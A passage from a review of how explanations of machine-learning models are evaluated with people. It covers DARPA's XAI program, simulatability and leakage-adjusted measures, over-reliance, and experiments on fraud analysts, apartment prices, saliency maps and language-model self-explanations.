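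Article 15(1)(h) is more promising for people who want an explanation, since it entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision and its likely consequences. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) describes an intense debate among experts over whether these provisions were a framework for explainable decisions or too vague to put into practice.

On either reading, these provisions did not require anyone to test an explanation on people. At most, the word "meaningful" implies that the recipient should be able to understand the information, which somebody would have to check. The GDPR therefore accounts better for the growing interest in explanations than for the turn to user studies. Even for that interest, the evidence is mostly that researchers mentioned the law in their introductions. Researchers tend to list every reason their topic matters, so these mentions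 are weak evidence of what they would have done without the law.

### DARPA's program

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, required user tests and paid for them. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), focused on end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue. It set out three levels of evaluation six months before Doshi-Velez and Kim published theirs. Developers would run automated checks whenever they liked, tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk perhaps once a month, and more intensive tests with people on complex tasks once a year.

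Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, told applicants that each team should combine a machine-learning group with an HCI group and could expect about $800,000 to $2 million a year. The program began in May 2017 with eleven such teams, which at those rates would have cost a total of $9–22 million a year. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation.

Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that the important measure of an explanation is how much it helps people, and that measuring this takes experiments, though automatic measurement would be convenient. The plan was to compare a system that explained everything it did with the same system giving partial explanations or none, and with a standard system that could not explain itself.

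In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later DARPA presentation, Turek counted 12,700 participants in the program's user studies, or about 1,150 for each of the eleven teams. A researcher guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, and the other 10,800 worked on their own, for example on Mechanical Turk.

DARPA's program is the clearest case of outside pressure changing what researchers did, because the funded teams had to run the tests. Its effect on other researchers is harder to judge. Abdul and colleagues credit DARPA with the surge of interest in XAI, but only in passing, and they do not use their map to test the claim. Miller and colleagues cited the call with approval, but WHI had first met two months before it came out. DARPA also gave applicants a 2015 example to follow, in which Kulesza and colleagues had built an explanation interface and evaluated how well its explanations worked.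 DARPA seems to have taken up an idea that some researchers already had and funded it on a much larger scale.

### Does a faithful explanation need a lay reader?

An accurate explanation of a model may be useful even if most people cannot use it. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, attribute the disagreement over what "explainable" means to the different concerns of several communities. Laypeople are only one audience. According to the summary in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, European guidelines on automated decisions also provide for audits in which designers, programmers and certifiers check that a system works as intended and does not discriminate. An auditor might accept a long, inelegant explanation if it was accurate. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) describes this trade-off between a model that people can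 read and a less readable stand-in that represents the original model's behavior more accurately.

Testing on laypeople could even do harm. If people prefer simple explanations to probable ones, crowdworkers asked to pick the better of two explanations may choose the one from the less faithful method.

An auditor is still a person, though, and researchers can measure whether an explanation helps her catch a fault. So this argument counts more against relying on laypeople as test subjects than against user studies in general. The argument is strongest when nobody reads the explanation. Turek describes a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, that uses explanation algorithms to find the evidence behind an image classifier's decision, compares it with the evidence from training, and can then correct a wrong answer. The technique raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on pictures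 of birds and by 1.4 points on both dogs and aircraft, and the researchers did not need a user study to measure the gains.

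## How is the usefulness of an explanation measured, and do easy test tasks predict real use?

Researchers have tested whether people given an explanation can predict what a model will do, whether they make better decisions with the model's help, and whether they rate the explanation as good. Predictions and ratings are much easier to collect than real decisions, and many studies collected only those. Such studies show how useful an explanation will be in practice only if predictions, ratings and decisions tend to improve together, which they did not in several experiments between 2020 and 2022.

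### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, a participant sees an input, usually with an explanation, and predicts the model's output. The score is the share of outputs the participant predicts correctly, whether or not the model is right. For example, if a model wrongly rejects a good applicant, "reject" is the correct prediction.

In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. In the earlier example of the woman refused a loan, the participant might predict whether she would get it after paying off £5,000 of her debt. She would not, because her score would rise from 15 to 25 and she needs 30. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed that people edit the input themselves until the output changes, as participants do in *Rules or Weights?* (2026). In *Evaluating Explainable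 AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave people ready-made changes instead, because that is easier on a large scale.

People can often guess the output from the input alone, so neither score means much without a comparison. The simulatability gain is the difference that explanations make:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

The gain is still misleading if the explanation reveals the answer. For example, LIME gives a predicted probability for the input it explains, so a participant can copy the prediction without learning anything about the model. According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies had tested people on the same inputs that the explanations were about.

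Their own forward test first has participants study 16 inputs with the model's outputs and predict the outputs for new inputs. Participants then study the same 16 again with explanations, and predict the outputs for the new inputs a second time. They never see an explanation of a test input, so they cannot copy the answer from it. Some of the improvement between the two rounds could still come from studying the examples twice, since no group repeated the steps without explanations.

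Hase and Bansal also chose the test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. Otherwise, if a model was right 80% of the time, a participant could score 80% just by giving the true answer. They required every participant to answer every question, because a method can look better than it is if people answer only the few cases its explanations cover.

It is harder to separate explanations from test inputs when a language model writes a sentence to explain each answer. The sentence is about that one input and usually includes the conclusion. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that even explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time for a set of common-sense questions, and 97% of the time for a set of sentence pairs. They did not consider this a fault, but they wanted to know what else the explanation contributed.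 They counted an explanation as leaking if an observer could name the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. Then they worked out the gain separately for the two groups of cases and took the average:

leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases)

The adjustment can make a large difference. With explanations from two models, the observer correctly predicted 93.7% and 93.9% of the outputs on the sentence pairs, but the adjusted scores were −15.8 and +0.6 points. The observer in these tests was itself a language model. When three of the researchers did the same task by hand on 600 cases, their results for individual cases correlated only weakly with the observer's (rank correlation 0.29).

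### Decisions and reliance

In a decision study, people see the model's output as a recommendation and then make up their own minds. Researchers can compute several measures from the same decisions:

- Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right.
- Over-reliance is the share of the model's wrong recommendations that people follow.
- Under-reliance is the share of its right recommendations that people reject.
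- Complementary performance means that the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone, or team accuracy > max(person alone, model alone).

This measure of over-reliance includes errors that people would have made without advice. Researchers can separate out these errors only if they ask for an answer before showing the recommendation. Complementary performance is the hardest of the four to test because it requires one group working with the model and another working without it.

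### Trust and satisfaction

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) wrote a questionnaire on satisfaction, which they defined as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They distinguished satisfaction from the "goodness" of an explanation, which independent researchers judge with a checklist. In the version printed in *Features of Explainability* (2022), users respond to eight statements, including that the explanation has sufficient detail, seems complete, and lets them judge when to trust the app. The questionnaire is still in use. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for instance, people answered each item on a five-point scale.

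To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting which items were essential, useful or unnecessary, and dropped one that many found confusing. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control, and bad ones that the researchers had deliberately made sparse and partly wrong. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scale can therefore probably be used to distinguish a decent explanation from a very poor one. The researchers theorized that satisfying explanations would help users understand the system better and so lead to better performance, but they did not test this here.

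*Position* (2020), a paper from that year's explanation workshop at IUI, argues that users' satisfaction ratings suit one or a few explanations, but that researchers need better ways to judge how good explanations are when assessing many.

Researchers measure trust in even more ways. The review *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* found that some studies used a single question and others recorded how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement is a risky measure of trust because people score well even when they follow bad advice.

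Ratings of explanations have not predicted performance in simulation tests well either. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For text, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in correct predictions, so they could not tell whether ratings and correct predictions were related. In the later study of written explanations, crowdworkers' ratings depended most on whether the explanation revealed the answer.

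### One hundred cases, worked through

Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with help from a model that is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, they follow 73 of its 80 right recommendations and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 76 of the right ones and 17 of the wrong ones. In a separate test, where they cannot see the model's output, they predict it correctly on 60 cases without explanations and 70 with them.

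| Measure | Formula | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | outputs predicted ÷ all cases | 60/100 = 60% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Agreement | recommendations followed ÷ all cases | 87/100 = 87% | 93/100 = 93% |
| Decision accuracy | right decisions ÷ all cases | (73 + 6)/100 = 79% | (76 + 3)/100 = 79% |
| Over-reliance | wrong recommendations followed ÷ wrong recommendations | 14/20 = 70% | 17/20 = 85% |
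| Under-reliance | right recommendations rejected ÷ right recommendations | 7/80 = 9% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Complementary performance | team > better of person and model alone | no (79% < 80%) | no (79% < 80%) |

The explanations made people more willing to accept whatever the model recommended, which removed three errors and added three others, so their decisions were no more accurate than before. A researcher who ran only the simulation test would report a gain of 10 points, and one who measured trust by agreement would report that trust had risen.

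Whether that exchange is harmless depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If following a wrong recommendation does three times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the total damage rises from 7 + (3 × 14) = 49 to 4 + (3 × 17) = 55.

The gain in simulation may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose the explanations gave away the output in 60 of the 100 cases, and correct predictions rose from 45 to 60 on those cases but fell from 15 to 10 on the other 40. All of the improvement then came from cases where people could read off the answer. Accuracy changed by +25 percentage points in the first group and −12.5 in the second, so the leakage-adjusted score, which averages the two, is 6.25.

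### Predicting an AI and using one

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the measures disagree in practice as well as in theory. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* reports two online experiments with nearly the same materials. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals, and the question for each was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI also answered, and the researchers made it wrong on a quarter of the meals. It explained its answers either by showing four meals it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized.

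In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the actual task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation in turn, 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 18 had no help.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
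| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meals** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI preferred and trusted the similar meals, while people who had to judge the food preferred and trusted the lists. In the actual task, people followed 52% of the AI's wrong recommendations when they saw the lists, compared with 37% when they saw similar meals. A designer who went by users' ratings in that task would have chosen the lists, which led to more over-reliance. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

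Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from mental effort. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict what it will do, but people judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. A third study fits this account. Eleven people did the actual task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people in the proxy task had. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. But eleven people are too few to settle this, and none of the three studies measured attention directly.

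Later papers have sometimes claimed more from these experiments than the results support. The experiments are good evidence that ratings from a proxy task may not carry over to a real one, and that ratings in a real task may not match performance, but they are weaker evidence about predictions. Neither experiment found an overall difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation, so the results of the two tasks agreed on that point. However, the proxy task missed the difference on the AI's errors. It also had no group without explanations, so it could not measure whether explanations improved simulation. In the actual task, explanations of either kind raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, and nobody knows whether a gain in simulation would have predicted that.

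### Automatic scores for heatmaps

Tests without participants are even easier to run. Researchers often score a saliency map by comparing it with a box a person has drawn around the object. In the "pointing game", the map passes if its brightest point is inside the box. Another score, intersection over union, divides the overlap between the highlighted region and the box by the total area they cover. A third score counts the map as correct if that ratio is above one half.

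Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared these scores with the performance of 320 laypeople. Each participant saw an image with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from one of two methods, GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation. Across images, the researchers correlated a heatmap's automatic score with how often people judged correctly with it. For GradCAM on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. For GradCAM on pictures of dog breeds, and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07, close to no relationship.

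This makes sense because a heatmap gets the top score for covering the dog, which does not help anyone decide whether the dog is the breed on the label. The heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the classifier was right or wrong.

The true relationship could be stronger than these figures suggest. On average, only about two people judged each ImageNet picture with each kind of explanation, so the human results for a single picture were very noisy, and noise pulls a correlation toward zero. The researchers also used only images that the classifier had labeled correctly. However, the conclusion is more credible because it agrees with what Colin and colleagues found for faithfulness scores when they compared whole methods instead of single images.

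In the same study, the results for a human-AI team varied with the task. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, accepting or rejecting labels by the classifier's confidence alone was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and with heatmaps they reached up to 88.8%. On the dog pictures, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier's 81.1%, but people who saw three similar training images reached 82.9%. Nguyen and colleagues had no group that worked without the classifier, so they could show that a team beat the AI but not that it beat people working alone.

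### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

Two studies of the same three fraud analysts came close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim called application-grounded evaluation, and they reached different conclusions.

The analysts review purchases from an online retailer when its fraud model cannot confidently classify them. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had them judge 200 purchases from the transaction data alone and 200 with the model's fraud score. The analysts then judged 300 more with each of three explanation methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, the last made for models built from decision trees). Each explanation listed six features, colored red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The researchers chose the purchases so that half were fraudulent.

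The analysts worked faster with the score, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, which is close to chance (p = 0.08, against the researchers' preset threshold of 0.10). Adding explanations seemed to bring accuracy back up to between 57% and 60%, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in a setting closer to the analysts' normal work. They used the true 15% fraud rate among reviewed purchases and let the analysts pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. There were 500 purchases in each condition. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and one listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

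In place of accuracy, their main measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. After talking to the analysts and studying past sales, they assumed that a legitimate customer would later spend three times the value of the current purchase, v. Approving a legitimate purchase is therefore worth 4v. Blocking it loses 0.8v on average, from a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later 3v. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses 3v, including card-company penalties and the fraud it attracts. So:

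revenue lost = (sum of 0.8v over blocked legitimate purchases + sum of 3v over approved frauds) ÷ (sum of 4v over all legitimate purchases)

The table gives the results of both studies. Times are average seconds per decision.

| Information shown | 2021: accuracy | 2021: time | 2022: accuracy | 2022: time | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
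| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| … with LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| … with SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| … with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| … with random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| … with irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

This time the score made the analysts more accurate, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue any further. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Random features did about as well as real explanations.

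The LIME condition had the highest accuracy in the 2022 study but also lost the most revenue. These differences could be due to chance, but accuracy is clearly a poor measure here. An analyst who approved every purchase would be right about 85% of the time, more often than in any of the seven conditions. She would also lose about 13% of the revenue if frauds and legitimate purchases had equal value, again more than in any condition.

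The analysts' own impressions were also misleading. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but they did not pass fewer purchases to a senior colleague. They rated the fake explanations poorly but performed about the same with them.

The second study is the better guide to the analysts' job, but it does not show that explanations are useless to them. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38–41% with real explanations, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop could be due to chance. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by the end. The times depend on an assumption too, because the researchers added ten minutes for every purchase passed to a senior colleague. Under that assumption, about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer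 such referrals.

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so no one can tell which change reversed the effect of the score. They suggest that a sample with far more fraud than usual may have distorted the analysts' expectations. If so, by balancing the sample, Jesus and colleagues made their study partly a proxy for real use, even though its experts, data and model were real.

### The case for cheap tests

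Amarasinghe and colleagues object that hardly anyone has to predict a model's output as part of their job. But the fraud studies show why researchers use such tasks. The retailer had only three analysts available, too few to assign different people to different conditions. Buçinca and colleagues, by contrast, recruited 200 people for the proxy task, paying each $2 for about seven minutes. They accept that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow the field, and they call for cheap tests that predict real outcomes.

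Prediction tasks also give researchers more control, because they can find the correct answer for any input by running the model, whereas nobody may ever learn whether a particular blocked purchase was fraudulent. Someone who can predict a model's output may also be better at noticing where the model goes wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) connects simulation tests to the broader aim of knowing when a model is likely to be right, and uses counterfactual simulation to evaluate explanations from language models.

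In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tried to make tests that are easy to run more relevant by building them around a particular use. The researcher first decides what question the user has to answer, such as whether the training data contained an error. She then creates many examples of what a participant would see, including the explanation, and pairs each with the correct answer. She trains a second machine-learning model on these examples and tests it on new ones. If the model does much better with one kind of explanation than another, that kind contains more of the information needed to answer the question, and the researcher can then test it in a study with people.

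Chen and colleagues compared these simulated users with human results on three tasks. They took the human results for forward simulation from Hase and Bansal and recruited 80 people for each of the other two tasks, 20 per condition. The simulated results below are from the largest setting they tried.

| Task | Shown to the user | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
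| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Say whether raising a feature raises the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Spot a model trained on faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulated users scored much higher than people, but the same explanations mostly helped both. The best method for the simulated users depended on the question. LIME was far better than SHAP for predicting the effect of a change, and SHAP was far better for finding the faulty data.

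The first comparison is the least convincing. The simulated user saw LIME's explanation of the same input whose output it had to predict. Hase and Bansal had designed their test to avoid this kind of leak. The human figures also combine results from their forward and counterfactual tests. The other two comparisons are fairer because people and simulated users answered the same questions with the same information.

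*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied the method to the fraud task, and its results generally agreed with those of the 2022 analyst study. The agreement is encouraging, but the analyst study's results were easy to match because they were mostly null.

Chen and colleagues recommend using simulated users to choose which explanations to test on people, but not to replace the people. Rong and colleagues agree that replacement is not yet realistic, and want simulations to include more of how humans think. Simulated users currently learn to use whatever information helps, and do not represent people who skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many of their participants did this with the lists of ingredients.

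## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Explanations sometimes help people predict what a model will do, but most comparisons in experiments published between 2018 and 2022 showed no clear effect. The explanations that clearly worked raised the share of correct predictions by 6 to 21 percentage points. People who could predict a model well were not always better at noticing its mistakes.

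### Reading rules about aliens

In the earliest of these experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues wrote sets of if-then rules by hand instead of using a real model. They told participants that a machine-learning system had worked out the rules by studying aliens. Participants had no prior knowledge of what aliens like to eat, so they had to rely on the rules. For each question, they saw some facts about an alien, the rules and a recommended meal, and judged whether the meal fitted the rules. A parallel version used symptoms and medicines. Strictly speaking, this tests whether people can check an output, which is easier than predicting one.

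Each extra line of rules added three to four seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added five to eight seconds. For example, one set of rules defined "windy" as the alien coughing or checking the news, then used "windy" in a later rule. The researchers expected such definitions to help, but people were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the condition instead. Accuracy changed little.

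The following year, most of the same team added a prediction task in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Participants read the facts and the rules and chose a meal or medicine themselves. They also answered counterfactual questions about whether changing one fact would change the result. New concepts slowed people down by up to about 20 seconds and longer rule sets by about 10, while repeating the same terms in several rules made little difference. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. People got counterfactual questions wrong more often than prediction questions.

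Both teams asked participants to put accuracy before speed, which may be why the difficulty showed up as extra time. They also excluded 148 of 600 participants in the first study and 533 of 900 in the second, nearly all for failing practice questions, so the people who remained were unusually good at the task. Because everyone saw a complete set of rules, the studies measured how much work it takes to read an explanation but could not show whether having one is better than having none.

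### Predicting apartment prices

The apartment-price study described earlier, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), did use a real model. It consisted of four experiments with 3,800 people in total and was published at CHI in 2021. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 788 square feet, it predicts $350,000 + $788,000 − $260,000 = $878,000. The eight-feature model has six more weights, for features such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

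In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, seeing the model's weights helped people predict its prices only when the model had two features. People who saw those two weights predicted best. People who saw all eight weights of the larger model predicted worst, behind even those who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth to bring them closer to the US average, gave the same result.

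The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model valued it at $1,516,000 because it adds the same amount for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. In both experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. They also did worse on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-feature model priced at $1,190,000.

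In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer caused harm. The harm returned in the fourth experiment, where 800 people saw the two-feature model's prediction before giving an estimate. But when the researchers added a message pointing out the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference.

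Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked what was strange about the apartment because the weights gave them too much to look at. The fourth experiment fits that account, although nobody measured where people looked. The evidence comes from a few odd apartments and one kind of model, a sum of weighted features. It is still a strong warning, because the harm appeared in three of four large experiments and the team registered its hypotheses in advance.

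### Five methods on text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of two neural networks, whose outputs people can't work out by adding up a few weights. One judged whether excerpts from movie reviews were positive, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

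The study compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule, and inputs that satisfy the rule nearly always get the same output. The decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips. The prototype method uses a network that classifies each input by the known example most similar to it, and shows that example. The composite method combines the other four. The table gives the percentage-point change in people's correct predictions after they saw explanations.

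| | Movie reviews | Personal records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. The table contains 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would pass by chance. The margins of error were wide, between 8 and 13 points, because each combination of method and data had only about four tests. A five-point improvement would probably have gone unnoticed. The results are better evidence that LIME helps with tabular data than that the other methods don't help.

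One of the movie reviews shows how an explanation can fail. The network rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. Participants then had to predict its output for a version with a few words changed, including "teary" in place of "bittersweet". The network rated this version negative. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" makes the output positive, which did not help once that word was replaced. LIME gave small weights to the changed words, so its explanation gave no sign that changing them would matter. After participants saw explanations, 7 of 13 responses were right, and no method had improved on the earlier guesses.

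### Image explanations

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that saliency maps made people slightly better at predicting a network's answers. In the experiment, 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a network would recognize a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, they could study 12 similar photographs and the network's answers for them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of those 12, and half saw the network's numerical scores. People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph in 14. The scores had no significant effect.

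Even the better group did poorly. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, counting false alarms, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants as a whole mostly expected the network to be right. They correctly predicted its answer on 79% of the photographs it classified correctly, but on only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses.

The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among those who saw maps, 84% of the listed features were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% among those who didn't. That could be a drawback if the network was responding to something like brightness or contrast, which a map can't mark because it has no specific location.

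Colin and colleagues found the largest gain. They tested six kinds of saliency map on three tasks, with about 30 people per condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five examples, then predicted the network's output for seven new images shown without explanations. The percentages below are averages over the three rounds.

In the first task, the network told huskies from wolves largely by the image backgrounds. People without maps predicted its output correctly 62% of the time, while people who had studied Grad-CAM maps did so 82% of the time. Two other methods also helped significantly. The second task used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. Three methods raised people's accuracy from 75% to 83–85%. The plain gradient map was among the best methods on leaves but one of the worst on huskies.

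The third task used two similar animals, the kit fox and the red fox, which the network often confused. No method helped. People scored 60% without maps and between 54% and 60% with them. Grad-CAM, which had the highest average on the husky task, had the lowest on this one.

Colin and colleagues attribute this to a limit Rudin had pointed out: a saliency map shows only which parts of an image a network uses. Someone who sees snow highlighted around a husky can guess the rule, but a highlighted ear is much less informative when two kinds of fox differ in the shape of their ears. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This explanation is plausible but not established, because they compared only three tasks, which differed in many other ways.

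### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), from a group at Princeton University, tested whether image explanations help people tell when a model is right. In total, 950 people took part in 19 studies of four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of an image to small patches from training images.

In one task, participants saw a single output with its explanation and judged whether the output was correct. Depending on the method and the images, they accepted 66–76% of the correct outputs and 54–67% of the wrong ones. So the explanations contained some useful information, but participants believed most of the model's mistakes.

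In the main task, participants saw four possible answers for a picture, each with its own explanation but no name, and picked the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on photographs of birds, people picked the right answer 71% of the time when the model was right and 26% when it was wrong. With the other three methods, they picked the right answer between 34% and 55% of the time when the model was right.

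For the two heatmap methods, participants also had to say which of the four answers the model had chosen. BagNet always chooses the answer whose heatmap shows the most evidence, so participants only had to find the reddest map, but they often couldn't tell which one it was. For the bird photographs, they identified BagNet's choice 50% of the time when the model was right and 30% when it was wrong.

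Kim and colleagues compared these scores with guessing and had no group without explanations, since people who saw neither names nor explanations would have had no basis for answering. The results therefore can't be compared directly with the gains in the other studies. The team also simplified the more complicated explanations. ProtoTree's full tree has 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in early trials, so participants made only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the numerical match scores that these models use, so people were not following the model's own process. This criticism is fair for the prototype results but does not apply to the heatmaps.

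### Where were the gains?

The table collects the clearest comparisons between people with and without explanations of a neural network.

| Experiment | Material | Explanation | Correct without | Correct with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | Huskies and wolves | Grad-CAM | 62% | 82% |
| Hase and Bansal | Personal records | LIME | 71% | 82% |
| Colin and colleagues | Leaves | SmoothGrad | 75% | 85% |
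| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Cats and horses | Saliency maps | 55% | 61% |
| Hase and Bansal | Movie reviews | Five methods | 63% | 61–66% |
| Colin and colleagues | Two kinds of fox | Six methods | 60% | 54–60% |

Explanations seem to help most when the model relies on something that a person can name and look for in the next case. Snow is one example, and a column in a table is another because it means the same thing for every applicant. A word in a review fits less well because its meaning can change from one sentence to the next. The two-feature apartment model also fits, since a person can apply the same two weights to every apartment. This is an after-the-fact interpretation of a few experiments that were not designed to test it. The experiments also give little reason to prefer one method everywhere, as Grad-CAM's results on huskies and foxes show.

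### Is predicting a model the same as understanding it?

Colin and colleagues argue that being able to predict a model's output is more or less the same as understanding the model. They see little reason to deny that someone who has worked out a model's rules, and can use them to predict its output on new inputs, understands it. A prediction test is harder to pass by accident than a question about whether an explanation seems clear.

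But people can predict well for the wrong reasons, as someone would by always answering "yes" about the cats and horses. They can also predict badly when the explanation is complete. The eight weights fully described the apartment model, but few people can multiply and add eight numbers in their heads. A low score may mean that the explanation was incomplete, or only that it was too much work to use.

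In the apartment experiments, people best predicted the two-feature model with visible weights, but seeing the weights made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who could not see the weights expected a lower prediction because they assumed the model accounted for the odd layout. That assumption was wrong, but it may have kept their own estimates closer to a sensible price. Testing how well people predict a model therefore doesn't measure how well they can judge whether it is right.

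### Replacing the person with a language model

In 2020, Hase and colleagues used a language model in place of a person to measure leakage. By 2026, many researchers were using models this way because they could run thousands of tests without recruiting anyone. The results depend heavily on which model makes the predictions.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested the explanations that language models write for their own answers. A model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and explained its answer. A second language model then predicted the first one's answer to a related question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Explanations raised the rate of correct predictions by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. The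 predictor could decline to predict if it judged that it had too little information, so part of the gain may come from declining less often.

Hong and Roth also tested people on 50 of the questions, with seven follow-ups each, and explanations helped these participants too. As in the study by Hase and Bansal, everyone worked without explanations first, so seeing the question a second time may have contributed to the improvement.

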